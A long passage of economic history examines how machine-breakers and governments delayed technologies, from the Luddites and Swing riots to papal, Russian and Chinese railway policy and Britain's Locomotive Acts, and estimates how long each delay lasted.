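Between 1811 and 1816, workers in three regions broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice who had supposedly smashed a stocking frame with a hammer. The workers belonged to different trades and had different aims.

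The movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire. Most made stockings in village workshops on rented frames. Trade was poor, and some hosiers, the merchants who employed them, were cutting piece rates. Some also used wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from flat cloth, which women and apprentices could make with little training. The knitters destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames, by Horn's figures. At Bulwell in November 1811, they smashed all of one hosier's wide frames and left the standard ones alone.

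Hobsbawm classes these attacks as wage bargaining, and most of the evidence supports this. Knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute, and the attacks eased for some months after hosiers agreed in March 1811 to pay the old prices. *The Industrial Revolution* similarly describes the attacks as popular vengeance on rich or harsh owners. In a letter to the government that November, the Duke of Newcastle did blame a new machine that let employers replace men with women. But the wide frame was new only to stocking-making, and the knitters also broke ordinary frames whose owners paid too little. The knitters' defeat is therefore poor evidence about whether workers could keep out a new machine, even though "Luddite" now means someone who tries to.

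The Yorkshire Luddites attacked a new machine, the shearing frame. They were croppers, who did the same job as the Wiltshire shearmen. William Horsfall had installed frames near Huddersfield in 1807, and other large manufacturers followed from 1809. Randall thinks they delayed partly because they feared retaliation. From February 1812 croppers with blackened faces broke into small workshops at night, and by early April most of the small masters had lost their frames or taken them down. One of them, James Brook, had already dismantled his frame, but the croppers smashed it anyway. They did not damage his hand shears.

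Large mills were much harder to attack. A crowd of about 300 wrecked one at Horbury, but William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and kept soldiers there every night. He and the soldiers fired on the attackers, fatally wounding two, until the rest withdrew. Croppers murdered Horsfall later that month. The small masters did not bring their frames back at once, but the large mills kept theirs running, so the small masters faced competitors with lower costs. The croppers had stopped the shearing frame only in small workshops, and Horn counts this among the short-lived successes.

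In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers attacked the newly profitable power looms. They burned a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms. Daniel Burton and Sons at Middleton beat off two attacks but then announced it would stop using its looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover the losses. Randall finds that the weavers won no concessions on the use of power looms.

Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in early 1812. The law did little to help prosecutors because informers did not want to send a neighbour to the gallows. Soldiers had more effect. The government sent about 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula to fight the French in 1808, and one estimate that includes the local militia reaches 35,000. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Smaller outbreaks of frame-breaking continued in the East Midlands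 until early 1817.

### The West of England against Yorkshire

The best example of textile workers delaying machinery is the resistance to shearing machines in the West of England. Horn dates the gig mill's return there to after 1815. Hobsbawm quotes an 1816 petition in which the petitioners recalled that "in time of War there was no giggs nor Frames at Trowbridge" and complained that the machines were now increasing every day. If the petitioners were right, the shearmen's campaign of 1802 kept the machines out of Trowbridge, an important Wiltshire cloth town, for about thirteen years.

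The delay relative to Yorkshire was shorter. Large manufacturers there installed shearing frames between 1807 and 1809, six to eight years before the frames became common around Trowbridge. Neither delay was durable. The gig mill may have been delayed for longer, since rioters destroyed one at Horningsham, near Frome, as early as 1767. But some Wiltshire clothiers introduced gig mills between then and 1802, so not all of that period counts as delay.

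Yorkshire is an awkward comparison because its croppers were resisting too, and men in both regions swore the same union oath. The gap of six to eight years measures only how much more the western shearmen achieved than the croppers did, so it probably understates the full effect of the shearmen's resistance. If William Hirst was right that western cloth stood up to the gig mill better, the West also had more reason to adopt that machine early.

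However, the petition describes only one town, and the petitioners wanted help against the machines. Some employers may also have welcomed an excuse not to buy them. Hobsbawm points out that new machines were rarely profitable at first, and that many employers bought them only because they feared being undercut. He thinks nobody can separate the effect of the shearmen's resistance from that of their employers' reluctance.

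Peace with France probably ended the delay. Griffin reports that nearly a third of a million discharged servicemen came home in 1816 and 1817, which must have weakened any group of workers that relied on being hard to replace. Parliament's 1809 repeal of the gig mill ban cannot have been enough by itself if Trowbridge stayed free of the machines for another six years.

The western woollen industry later lost most of its trade permanently to Yorkshire. Mokyr links this loss to resistance, arguing that industry declined where resistance was well organised. This may be right, but a shrinking trade also has less money for machines and less reason to buy them. The cloth districts of Essex and East Anglia declined as well, and Griffin attributes this to competition from Yorkshire, which had more capital and more machinery. The West might have declined in the same way without any resistance. And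 if resistance did ruin the western trade, it did so because Yorkshire had mechanised, so the country as a whole still got machine-finished cloth.

### Why the handloom weavers failed

Handloom weavers far outnumbered the shearmen and had at least as much to lose. Their largest attack came in April 1826, during a financial crisis. Over three days, crowds in Lancashire attacked 21 factories and broke about 1,000 power looms, which Horn values at £30,000. Soldiers fired on a crowd at Chatterton and killed several people.

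The attack had no visible effect on the spread of the power loom. The contemporary estimates that historians usually quote put the number in Britain at about 2,400 in 1813, 14,000 in 1820 and 55,000 in 1829. The rioters destroyed a small fraction of the country's looms, at a cost of about £30 each, and manufacturers added tens of thousands more within a few years.

Mokyr's explanation is that the weavers were too dispersed. He argues that resistance tends to succeed when the losers live close together, work in an old trade with its own institutions and have experience of acting collectively. The shearmen fit this description well. But the cotton weavers were also fairly well organised. In 1808 they ran a petitioning campaign and a region-wide strike, and won a 20% pay rise that did not last.

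Hobsbawm's account of the labour market explains more. Shearmen were few and highly skilled, and they kept much of their control over hiring even after some masters had bought machines. A clothier who installed a frame could lose the men he still needed for other work. The owner of a power-loom factory did not need handloom weavers, because he could recruit other people to mind the looms. If the weavers went on strike, their customers could buy from him.

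Timing also worked against the weavers. Manufacturers tended to install machines in good years, when weavers had plenty of work and little reason to riot. When trade collapsed, as it did before the attacks of 1812 and 1826, the factories already had a workforce, and the handloom weavers could only attack from outside. Some employers sided with the weavers. In Rossendale, Lancashire, merchants and woollen manufacturers passed resolutions against the power loom some years before workers there smashed any. But these resolutions did not bind competitors elsewhere, just as a guild's rules had not bound the next town.

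### Britain and France

French crowds broke machines on a large scale two decades before the Luddites. In July 1789, as the Revolution began, woollen workers from Darnetal marched into the suburbs of Rouen, the centre of French efforts to copy English textile machinery. By the end of October rioters in the area had destroyed more than 700 jennies, including nearly all those that manufacturers had recently bought in England or built on the English pattern.

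In September 1789 a crowd in Troyes killed the mayor, who had been accused on placards of favouring machines. The city's rulers banned mechanised spinning the next day, although this put at least 800 people out of work. Manufacturers there dropped their plans to buy Arkwright's machines, and Horn finds no substantial new investment until Napoleon's Consulate (1799–1804). That is a delay of ten to fifteen years.

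One French crowd came close to attacking a general-purpose technology directly. In July 1789 miners and metalworkers from Saint-Étienne wrecked the machinery at a new coal mine whose owners planned to run it with steam engines. The crowd also objected to the company's plan to employ German labourers, so it is unclear how much the engines mattered to them. Jacques Sauvade, like Hargreaves, moved away after losing his workshop, which was in Saint-Étienne. He took his fork-making to the Vosges in eastern France, where it flourished.

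Horn argues that these attacks did more damage than the English ones because of the Revolution. French manufacturers had seen crowds overthrow the authorities and feared that new machines would provoke more attacks, while British manufacturers could expect the government to protect their mills. He thinks this helps explain why France was about a generation behind Britain in factory technology by 1815. Mokyr also thinks that French resistance was probably more successful, and that Britain's advantage was a government that consistently sided with innovators, though he warns that the size of the difference is hard to test.

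French repression was sometimes harsh. The authorities in Rouen hanged six people for the riots of August 1789 and placed cannon to cover the routes into the city. The larger difference from England was that some French officials gave way. Troyes banned the machines, and in 1792 officials in Amiens endorsed a proposal to limit their number. English magistrates sometimes sympathised with rioters too, but the government in London overruled them.

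The evidence that resistance held France back is strongest for the first three years. In August 1791, before France was at war, manufacturers in Troyes told the National Assembly that they had stopped investing because rioters so often attacked machines. They were asking for money, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, but their account fits what they did. After 1792 the effect of resistance is impossible to separate from that of war. Horn's own list of obstacles under Napoleon includes shortages of raw materials and skilled workers, poor transport, smuggling and, above all, the fortunes of war.

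Trade policy and wages mattered as well. A treaty of 1786 had opened France to English textiles, which gave French manufacturers a strong reason to mechanise, and the war removed much of that pressure. French wages were also lower than English ones, so a machine that replaced workers saved less money. Low wages can't be the whole explanation, since manufacturers in Normandy were installing English-style machines at a record rate just before the riots. But the French were copying British machines because Britain was already ahead in 1789, so the riots can't account for the full gap of a generation. Horn cites two earlier historians, Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, who concluded that workers' hostility was no serious obstacle to mechanisation in France. This looks wrong for Troyes, at least until 1792. Across France as a whole, resistance probably delayed mechanisation by some years, though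 by less than war and economic conditions did.

Machine-breakers sometimes failed even without harsh repression. Between 1816 and 1821, woollen workers in a few southern French towns opposed a new shearing machine with rotating blades. They broke two of the machines. Nobody died and no court convicted anyone, but manufacturers kept installing the machines.

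## The threshing-machine riots of 1830 and what followed

The last great wave of machine-breaking in England took place on farms. In the second half of 1830, labourers attacked more than 500 threshing machines, which were taking away their winter work. The threshing machine was not a general-purpose technology, but Hobsbawm thought these attacks were more effective than any other machine-breaking, including the Luddites'. Economists have since tried to measure the attacks' effect parish by parish.

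### Threshing by hand and by machine

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Labourers beat the cut corn with a flail, a stick hinged to a long handle. The work was slow and could wait until winter, when farms had little else for them to do. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, cite an estimate that threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury, whose parish had no threshing machines, reckoned that its barns could keep at least fifteen men threshing until May.

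Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, invented the first successful threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and they spread slowly until about 1810, when prices fell and the machines improved. A worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-powered machine as with a flail, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. These figures are rough because they rest on 24 horse-powered machines and only three water-powered ones, according to the appendices to an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019). The one hand-powered machine with usable figures saved no labour.

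The men who lost threshing work had few alternatives. Women and boys could tend the new machines, which created no skilled jobs for the men. Under the Poor Laws, each parish had to support its own poor but not outsiders, so moving to look for work was risky. In a survey published in 1834, unemployment among farm labourers was on average about 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer. The gap was about two points wider in parishes with threshing machines.

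### The Swing riots

The riots began in Kent in late August 1830, and by the end of 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, though most took place before May 1831. Only about one incident in six was an attack on a threshing machine. Rioters also set fires, demanded higher wages and forced out the officials who ran poor relief. Many farmers received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", a mythical leader who gave the riots their name.

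The machines were one of several grievances. The harvest had been poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium may have encouraged the first rioters. In previous decades, landowners had enclosed much of the common land where labourers kept a cow or a few sheep, leaving many families dependent on wages. In Hobsbawm's terms, the riots combined wage bargaining with hostility to the machine. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage.

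The government was slow to respond but eventually sent in troops. The courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted, usually to transportation to Australia. The return of farm work in the spring of 1831 also did much to end the riots.

### Machines as a cause of the riots

No census of threshing machines exists, so Caprettini and Voth looked for them in newspaper advertisements for farm sales and leases, which often listed the farm's equipment. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 and found 549 relevant advertisements, then added machines described in county surveys of farming. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

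This comparison could overstate the effect of machines on riots if some other feature of a parish attracted both, or understate it if farmers avoided machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, a variable that affects riots only through its effect on machines. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy, clay-rich soils. A parish on clay had less use for the machine, however angry its labourers were.

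Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil. They had fewer than 20 riots per 100 parishes, compared with more than 40 in the parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil type had no clear relationship with unrest, which suggests that heavy-soil parishes were not simply more peaceful.

Wheat farms might have had more winter unemployment even without machines. In that case soil would have affected riots directly, not only through the machines. Caprettini and Voth calculate that direct effects would have to account for about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots before their result lost statistical significance. That is possible but would be surprising, because soil predicted little of the unrest in earlier decades.

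The size of the estimated effect needs more caution. In the estimate based on soil, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. Taken literally, the larger figure would mean the recorded machines caused more riots than took place. It is probably too high because most machines never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these, or 11%, had advertised one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

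### Adoption after the riots

Hobsbawm wrote in 1952 that after the riots "the thrashing machines did not return on anything like the old scale". Voth and Caprettini tested this claim in their working paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised October 2019). They collected advertisements mentioning threshing or mowing machines from eight years between 1832 and 1853, and compared rural parishes at different distances from the nearest attack on a threshing machine. They left out parishes more than 35 km away because wheat districts had more use for the machines.

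A parish at the average distance from an attack adopted 42% more machines than a parish where one took place, so the attacked parish had about 30% fewer. The average distance was apparently short, since the paper's estimates imply roughly 10 to 14 km.

A separate comparison used patents from 1833 to 1843 to count inventors. A parish 32 km from an attack, the average distance in that larger sample, had a third more inventors than a parish with an attack. Voth and Caprettini describe the decline in patenting as lasting for decades, but their patent data cover only about ten years. They also excluded parishes near the main manufacturing centres, whose inventors registered about three-quarters of all patents in the period, so the result, even if right, concerns a small part of English invention.

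The 2020 journal article leaves out both results. So does the December 2019 version, even in the appendices prepared for online publication, and the period listed for Caprettini and Voth's (2020) replication files ends in 1831. Lack of space could explain the omission from a short article but not from its appendices. The results could still be correct, but they have had less scrutiny than the finding that machines caused riots.

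The riots may not have caused the whole 42% gap. The sample has only about 400 recorded machines in 6,500 parishes, so the gap amounts to roughly two recorded machines per hundred parishes. If newspapers missed machines at random, this would mainly make the estimate less precise. But farmers near the riots had good reason not to announce in the newspaper that they owned a threshing machine, so some of the gap may reflect fewer advertisements rather than fewer machines.

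Neighbouring parishes also resemble one another, so the 6,500 parishes provide less evidence than 6,500 independent ones would. When the working paper allows for this in its analysis of what caused the riots, the margins of error widen noticeably. It reports no such check for the aftermath.

Cheap labour is a more serious problem for the comparison of what happened after the riots, which does not use the soil method. Caprettini and Voth adjust for earlier machines, population density and several other characteristics, but not for wages or unemployment. Labourers were most likely to riot where there were too many of them for the available work, and in those places a labour-saving machine saved a farmer little money. The agricultural writer James Caird, who toured England in 1850 and 1851, described an Oxfordshire farmer with so many hands "thrown upon him" that he had them dig with spades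 instead of ploughing. Caprettini and Voth cite this as evidence that fear of protest discouraged machinery, but it fits a surplus of labour at least as well.

The Poor Laws gave farmers another reason to hesitate about using machines. A farmer who dismissed his threshers saved their wages, but the parish then had to support them, largely from taxes on farmers like him. Some farmers may have been glad of an excuse to give up their machines, as some clothiers in the West of England perhaps were. Caprettini and Voth suggest that farmers may already have been wary of installing machines in restless areas in the early 1800s, though the evidence is weak. If so, part of the later gap existed before the riots. Adjusting for earlier machines helps, but the records of them are just as patchy.

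Other errors would make the estimate too small. Farmers 10 km from an attack had surely heard about it, and if they also put off buying machines, comparing them with farmers in the attacked parish would miss part of the effect. Attacked parishes had shown some demand for threshing machines before 1830, so without the riots they might have bought more than their neighbours.

We cannot use the gap in adoption between riot-hit and quieter parishes to work out how long the riots delayed adoption nationally. If the riots frightened farmers everywhere equally, there would be no gap, even though adoption had slowed across the whole country. There would be a large gap but no national loss if makers sold their machines in quieter parishes instead.

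### Converting the gap into years

A gap in the number of machines becomes a delay only with an assumption about how fast that number was growing. Suppose that machines in both groups of parishes grew at the same steady rate g, and that the riot parishes were simply behind. The riot parishes would then reach their neighbours' current level after t years, where exp(gt) = 1.42. This gives:

t = ln(1.42) / g ≈ 0.35 / g

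| Annual growth in machines | Delay implied by a 42% gap (years) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 35 |
| 2% | 18 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 4 |

Depending on the growth rate, the 42% gap could mean a brief setback or a delay of a generation. The delay reaches twenty years, and so counts as durable, only if growth was below about 1.75% a year.

The advertisements list about 18 threshing machines a year across England and Wales between 1800 and mid-1830, and about 65 threshing and mowing machines a year in the sampled years after the riots. That implies growth of roughly 4% to 5% a year, and a delay of seven or eight years. Growth in threshing machines alone was probably slower, because the later count includes mowing machines and there may have been more newspapers to search. A reasonable guess is a delay of around ten years if the riots caused the whole gap, or less if cheap labour caused part of it.

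The calculation also assumes that adoption in the riot parishes followed the same path as in neighbouring parishes, only later. If surplus labour kept some farmers from ever wanting a machine, adoption in those parishes would have levelled off at a lower level, and the difference couldn't be expressed as a delay in years. The data end in 1853, so they can't show whether or when the gap closed.

### The return of machine threshing

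The increase in advertisements fits poorly with Hobsbawm's claim, if he meant the whole country. Even near the attacks, the shortfall of about 30% is much smaller than his wording suggests. He may still have been right about particular villages, or about the first few years after 1830, which the working paper does not examine separately.

Steam eventually made machine threshing normal in the riot counties. In the 1840s manufacturers began to sell portable steam engines that contractors could haul from farm to farm, so farmers no longer had to buy their own machines. Steam threshing became common in the south and east during the 1850s, although some small farms used flails for much longer. Winter labour also became less plentiful as labourers left for the towns. Newspaper notices of farm sales probably missed many of the new machines because contractors owned them.

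Between twenty and thirty years passed between the riots and the general use of steam threshers in these counties. That is an upper limit on any delay the riots caused, not an estimate of it, because the portable steam engine was not on sale in 1830. The riots could have held back only the horse- and water-powered machines that already existed. No evidence suggests that they slowed the development of the steam engine that replaced those machines.

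## Governments against railways, steam carriages and electric light, 1820s to 1900s

Steam power itself met little organised resistance, which Mokyr explains by looking at who stood to lose. Steam would make the valuable sites of water mills worthless, but the mill owners could buy steam engines, and in Lancashire they did. A ruler who expected a technology to weaken his hold on power had no similar way to protect himself. In the nineteenth century several governments refused or restricted general-purpose technologies, such as railways and electricity, or direct uses of one, such as the steam carriage. These restrictions usually covered a whole country, so their effects should be visible in national figures.

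### The Pope's refusal

Gregory XVI, pope from 1831 to 1846, ruled much of central Italy as well as the Church. Several groups asked him for permission to build railways, and according to *Questione Stato Pontificio*, a study of the papal railways, he was hostile to all of them. In a popular story, he jokingly called the *chemin de fer* (railway) a *chemin d'enfer* (road to hell). Pearse (2016), in *Did the Catholic church oppose street lights?*, found no reliable source for the story. A French book of 1867 attributes the joke to the Archbishop of Rennes.

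Gregory's motives seem to have been political. Pearse quotes James Whiteside, who wrote in 1848 that the Pope would not hear of railways once he understood that his subjects in Bologna might visit him in Rome "en masse". Bologna had rebelled against papal rule in 1831. Whiteside was a hostile witness, but Gregory's government ran three steam tugs on the Tiber from 1842, which suggests that he had no objection to steam itself.

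The kingdom of Naples opened Italy's first railway in 1839. The Papal States opened their first, a 19 km line from Rome to Frascati, seventeen years later, in July 1856. Gregory's refusal directly explains only the first seven years of that gap. His successor, Pius IX, favoured railways from the start of his reign, but revolution drove him out of Rome in 1848. According to Turismo Roma's *Pius IX's train at Centrale Montemartini*, he ordered several lines when he returned in 1850. If Gregory had allowed railways, some lines might have been running before the revolution, so he may also be responsible for part of the remaining ten years.

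The papal lines soon caught up. By 1870 they covered more than 300 km (Aleteia, *The first pope to travel by train*, 2021). The Pope had by then lost most of his territory to the new kingdom of Italy and ruled only the region around Rome, about 4% of the peninsula. Relative to area, his network was roughly in line with the rest of Italy's. A change of pope had ended the block, which probably delayed railways by around ten years.

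### Why a ruler might block a technology

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) modelled rulers like Gregory in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. A new technology makes the country richer, and the ruler can tax the gains. But it may also erode the advantages that keep the ruler in office, for example by making new people rich or helping opponents to organise. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "political replacement effect".

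A simplified version shows how it works. Let V be the value of staying in power, and G the extra revenue that the technology would bring. The ruler loses power with probability p if he blocks the technology and with probability q if he adopts it. He blocks it when

(1 − p)V > (1 − q)(V + G)

The table uses invented probabilities, with V = 100 and G = 20.

| Ruler's position | p (block) | q (adopt) | Value of blocking | Value of adopting |
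|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0 | 0.05 | 100 | 114 |
| Few rivals, but vulnerable | 0.10 | 0.40 | 90 | 72 |
| Many strong rivals | 0.60 | 0.60 | 40 | 48 |
| Vulnerable, with a foreign enemy | 0.45 | 0.40 | 55 | 72 |

Only the ruler in the second row blocks the technology. A secure ruler can adopt it with little risk. A ruler with many strong rivals may lose power whatever he does, and blocking the technology would give his subjects another reason to replace him. A foreign enemy changes the vulnerable ruler's decision because a backward country may lose the next war. The ruler in the second row blocks the technology whenever the value of power, V, is more than twice G, so rulers with the most to lose are the most likely to block it.

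Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to the nineteenth century. According to Reason's *Why Economic Backwardness Persists*, they argue that elites in Britain and Germany allowed industry because they were secure enough to do so, American politicians because they had to compete for votes, and Japan's rulers because they feared colonisation. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary blocked development because they were insecure and depended on income from a semi-feudal peasantry. Reason calls this account "somewhat potted history". More broadly, Arslanov (2016) finds a systematic bias in how the two economists interpret historical cases in their work on institutions and growth.

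### Austria and Russia

Francis I of Austria and Nicholas I of Russia are the standard examples of emperors who held back railways. The track lengths below, in kilometres, come from Modern History Sourcebook's *Spread of Railways in 19th Century*.

| Country | 1840 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | 144 | 4,543 | 18,507 | 36,330 |
| Russia | 27 | 1,626 | 22,865 | 53,234 |
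| Germany | 469 | 11,089 | 33,838 | 51,678 |
| France | 496 | 9,167 | 23,089 | 38,109 |
| Italy | 20 | 2,404 | 9,290 | 16,429 |
| Spain | none | 1,917 | 7,490 | 13,214 |

Austria's railway network was more than ten years behind Germany's, with less track in 1860 than the German states had in 1850. German History in Documents and Images' *Figures Demonstrating the Success of German Railway Construction, 1850–1873* gives the German total for 1850 as 5,875 km.

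Francis cannot be responsible for much of the gap with Germany. He allowed a horse-drawn railway in the 1820s but refused a steam line north from Vienna. This block also ended with a change of ruler. Francis died in 1835, and the government of his successor, Ferdinand, licensed the line the next year. Its first trains ran around the end of 1837, two years after Germany's first steam railway opened, and most of the gap developed after that.

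Poverty does not explain the gap well either. *The Political Economy of Industrialization* (Shchukin, 2026) reproduces Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. In 1830 Germany scored 9, Austria-Hungary 8 and Russia 7. By 1860 Germany had reached 15 and Austria-Hungary 11, but railways had helped to cause that difference, so it cannot be treated simply as a cause of railway building. Terrain is a better explanation. Much of northern Germany is flat, while the line from Vienna to the port of Trieste had to cross the Alps and was not complete until 1857. Germany was also divided into dozens of states, each afraid that traffic would bypass it, much as towns had feared losing trade to neighbours with better looms.

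Russia lagged further behind than Austria-Hungary. In 1860 Germany had nearly 300 km of track per million people, Austria-Hungary and Spain had 120 to 130, and Russia had only about 20. Spain was also poor and mountainous and opened its first mainland line only in 1848. It reached the same level as Austria-Hungary with no emperor opposing railways, so poverty and mountains might explain Austria's position. They do not explain why Russia, which is mostly flat, had so much less.

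In Russia, Nicholas I's finance minister, Egor Kankrin, thought railways a waste of capital and feared that they would make people restless. But Nicholas approved a short line near St Petersburg, which opened in 1837, and in 1842 he overruled most of his ministers to order the line from St Petersburg to Moscow. These decisions suggest that he was not determined to keep railways out, although he did little to extend the network beyond the Moscow line, which opened in 1851.

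Then Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–1856. It had no railway to the Crimea and had to supply its army by cart, while Britain and France sent their troops by sea. Nicholas died during the war, and in 1857 his son Alexander II chartered a company to build a large network. The company soon ran short of money and built far less than it had planned. The network grew rapidly only in the later 1860s and 1870s, with heavy state support. By 1880 Russia had almost as much track as France, though it was a far larger country.

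If Nicholas had wanted a network in the early 1840s, he would have faced the same shortage of money, and probably a worse one. His caution may have delayed Russia's railways by five to fifteen years, but the upper end assumes that foreign investors would have paid for them. Either delay is within the ordinary variation between countries.

Shchukin offers a rival to Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the same fear of losing power leads landowning rulers to *build* railways. Capitalists might help to overthrow the landowners, hoping to take office themselves. But a revolution might instead bring the workers to power, and in the model the workers would confiscate everything. Let r be the capitalists' income, m the value of holding office, and w the chance that a revolution puts the workers in charge. Capitalists stay loyal when the income they risk is at least as large as the office they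 might win:

w × r ≥ (1 − w) × m

Railways raise capitalists' income (r), so a ruler can win their support by building them. The ruler needs fewer railways when capitalists are more afraid of the workers (a higher w). Capitalists' income must reach four times the value of office if w is 0.2, but only equal it if w is 0.5.

Shchukin's model fits Prussia, where a landed aristocracy encouraged railways, and perhaps Austria after the revolutions of 1848. The model comes without a statistical test, and its assumption of total confiscation is a strong one. But it poses a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson, because the same insecurity could lead one ruler to build railways and another to forbid them. To distinguish between the models, historians would need to measure each ruler's security independently of his railway policy. This is difficult because the Habsburgs and the Hohenzollerns of Prussia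 both faced revolutions in 1848, and it is hard to say which family was more secure in 1835.

### China and the Woosung railway

China's government removed a working railway. In 1876 a company backed by the British trading house Jardine Matheson opened a line of about 15 km between Shanghai and Woosung, a port at the mouth of the river. The company had said the land was for a road, and it never got permission for a railway. The British diplomat William Mayers privately complained that it had acted "without troubling the Chinese Govt. for sanction". A Chinese official told Mayers that year that permission would not have been given anyway.

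The local authorities protested before the line opened, and in October 1876 the two sides agreed that China would buy it. The company ran trains for another year while the Chinese paid. Shen Baozhen, the regional governor-general, took possession in October 1877 and had the line dismantled. The rails went to Taiwan, where most of them rusted.

The line was popular and earned money, and about half of the company's shareholders were Chinese. *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877* (Pong, 1973) shows that Shen had opened coal mines in Taiwan with a mechanised tramway and had no basic objection to railways under Chinese control. He approved a plan to rebuild the Woosung line in Taiwan, but there was no money for it.

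Chinese officials objected, among other things, that railways would harm the livelihoods of carriers and boatmen, disturb *feng shui* (the harmony of buildings with the landscape) and help foreign armies move inland. Pong complains that historians long refused to take these objections seriously. The military objection was quite reasonable, since British and French troops had occupied Beijing in 1860. Mokyr describes this kind of resistance as a reaction to a package, in which people reject a technology because they expect foreign influence to come with it.

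In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a foreign threat makes rulers less likely to block a technology. Japan fits this pattern. Its government built the country's first railway in 1872 with British help, and Lee (2004), in *Railways, space and imperialism*, argues that Japan's railways strengthened the state and never served British imperialism. China is a problem for the model, because fear of invasion made officials there resist railways for decades, as they doubted that they could keep control of the lines. Lee notes that China's reformers knew how important railways were but still built few of them before 1894.

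China had 200 km of railway in 1890 and Japan had 2,333 km, according to figures reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, although Japan's population was roughly a tenth as large. After Japan defeated China in a war over Korea in 1895, the Chinese government began to sponsor trunk lines, borrowing heavily from foreigners to pay for them. Statistics Canada's *Statistical Year-Book* still listed only 401 miles (645 km) in China for 1901, compared with 25,525 miles in British-ruled India. By 1913 China had 9,854 km, nearly as much as the 10,986 km in Japan and Korea together.

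The local delay at Woosung is the most certain, because a railway already existed there. A new line opened on the route in 1898, about 21 years after the old one closed, so the delay was durable. Nationally, about 28 years passed between 1866–1867, when senior officials debated and rejected railways, and the change of policy in 1895. Lack of money must account for some of this, as it did in Taiwan. But Japan was also poor, and China could have borrowed abroad in the 1870s, as it later did, if its officials had accepted the foreign influence that came with the loans. Resistance probably delayed China's railways by about twenty years, which makes China a stronger case of durable national delay than Austria, Russia or the Papal States.

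Military defeat changed policy in both Russia and China, apparently faster than trade overcame the guilds. A government could tolerate expensive transport for decades, but not an army that arrived too late. Military pressure of this kind requires a rival that already has the technology. The Pope depended on French and Austrian troops for his defence and could hardly have won a war even with railways.

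### Steam carriages on British roads

In Britain, as Mokyr notes, private investors largely decided whether to build railways, although each new line needed an Act of Parliament. Steam carriages on ordinary roads fared worse. In 1831 Sir Charles Dance ran carriages designed by Goldsworthy Gurney between Gloucester and Cheltenham several times a day for about four months. Opponents covered part of the road with loose stones, and a carriage broke its axle.

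Tolls were a more lasting problem. Turnpike trusts, the local bodies that maintained main roads and charged for their use, set very high rates for steam carriages. On the road from Liverpool to Prescot, a steam carriage was to pay £2 8s, twelve times the 4s charged for a stagecoach. In 1831 a House of Commons committee found steam carriages practicable and reasonably safe and recommended lower tolls, but Parliament did not pass a general law to reduce them.

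The tolls probably put some services out of business, since no operator could pay twelve times a competitor's toll and match its fares. They are less likely to have caused the steam carriage itself to fail. Walter Hancock ran steam omnibuses in London during the 1830s, carried more than 12,000 passengers in 1836, and gave up around 1840, having made little money. The vehicles were heavy and needed frequent supplies of water and coke, and rough roads shook them apart. Their boilers could also be dangerous. Near Paisley in 1834, a wheel broke on a carriage designed by John Scott Russell, and the boiler burst, killing several passengers.

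Meanwhile, railways were taking the best long-distance traffic. A locomotive on smooth rails could pull far more than a carriage on gravel for the same fuel, and it did not have to share the track with horses. No other country had a lasting network of steam carriages by 1860 either, even though British turnpike trusts had no power there. Better treatment might have kept a few British routes open for some years and produced better boilers, but nothing suggests it would have put steam carriages into general use.

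### The Locomotive Acts

By the 1860s the main steam vehicles on British roads were traction engines, heavy machines that hauled loads and drove threshing machines. The Locomotive Act of 1861 set national rules and tolls for them and limited their speed to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. The Act of 1865 cut those limits to 4 and 2 miles an hour and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. An amendment in 1878 removed the general requirement for a flag, but someone still had to walk in front.

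Parliament was responding to real complaints, since the engines damaged roads and bridges and frightened horses. The rules did little harm to traction engines, which were slow anyway, and farmers and contractors bought thousands of these engines. But the law counted almost any vehicle that moved under its own power as a "locomotive", so the light petrol car that Karl Benz built in Germany in 1885 fell under the same British rules as a ten-ton steam engine.

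French firms were selling petrol cars regularly by about 1891, and motor races there soon attracted attention across Europe. British enthusiasts imported cars, drove them illegally and lobbied ministers. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules and set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, which officials then cut to 12. The success of cars in France and the hope of starting an industry at home were enough to change the law, without a war or a change of ruler.

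The Acts delayed the ordinary use of cars by about five years compared with France, or eight counting from Benz's first sales in 1888. The effect did not last long. By 1914 Britain had more motor vehicles on its roads than France, although France still made more cars.

The Acts may have caused a longer delay if they also prevented inventions. British engineers had little reason between 1865 and 1896 to develop a fast, light steam car that they could not legally drive. But French engineers were free to try, and the impressive steam carriages that Amédée Bollée built at Le Mans in the 1870s found few buyers. The small petrol engine that changed the market came from Germany. Engineering therefore seems to have been the main obstacle until the late 1880s, and the law seems to have been the main obstacle in Britain for a few years after that.

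### Electric light and cheap gas

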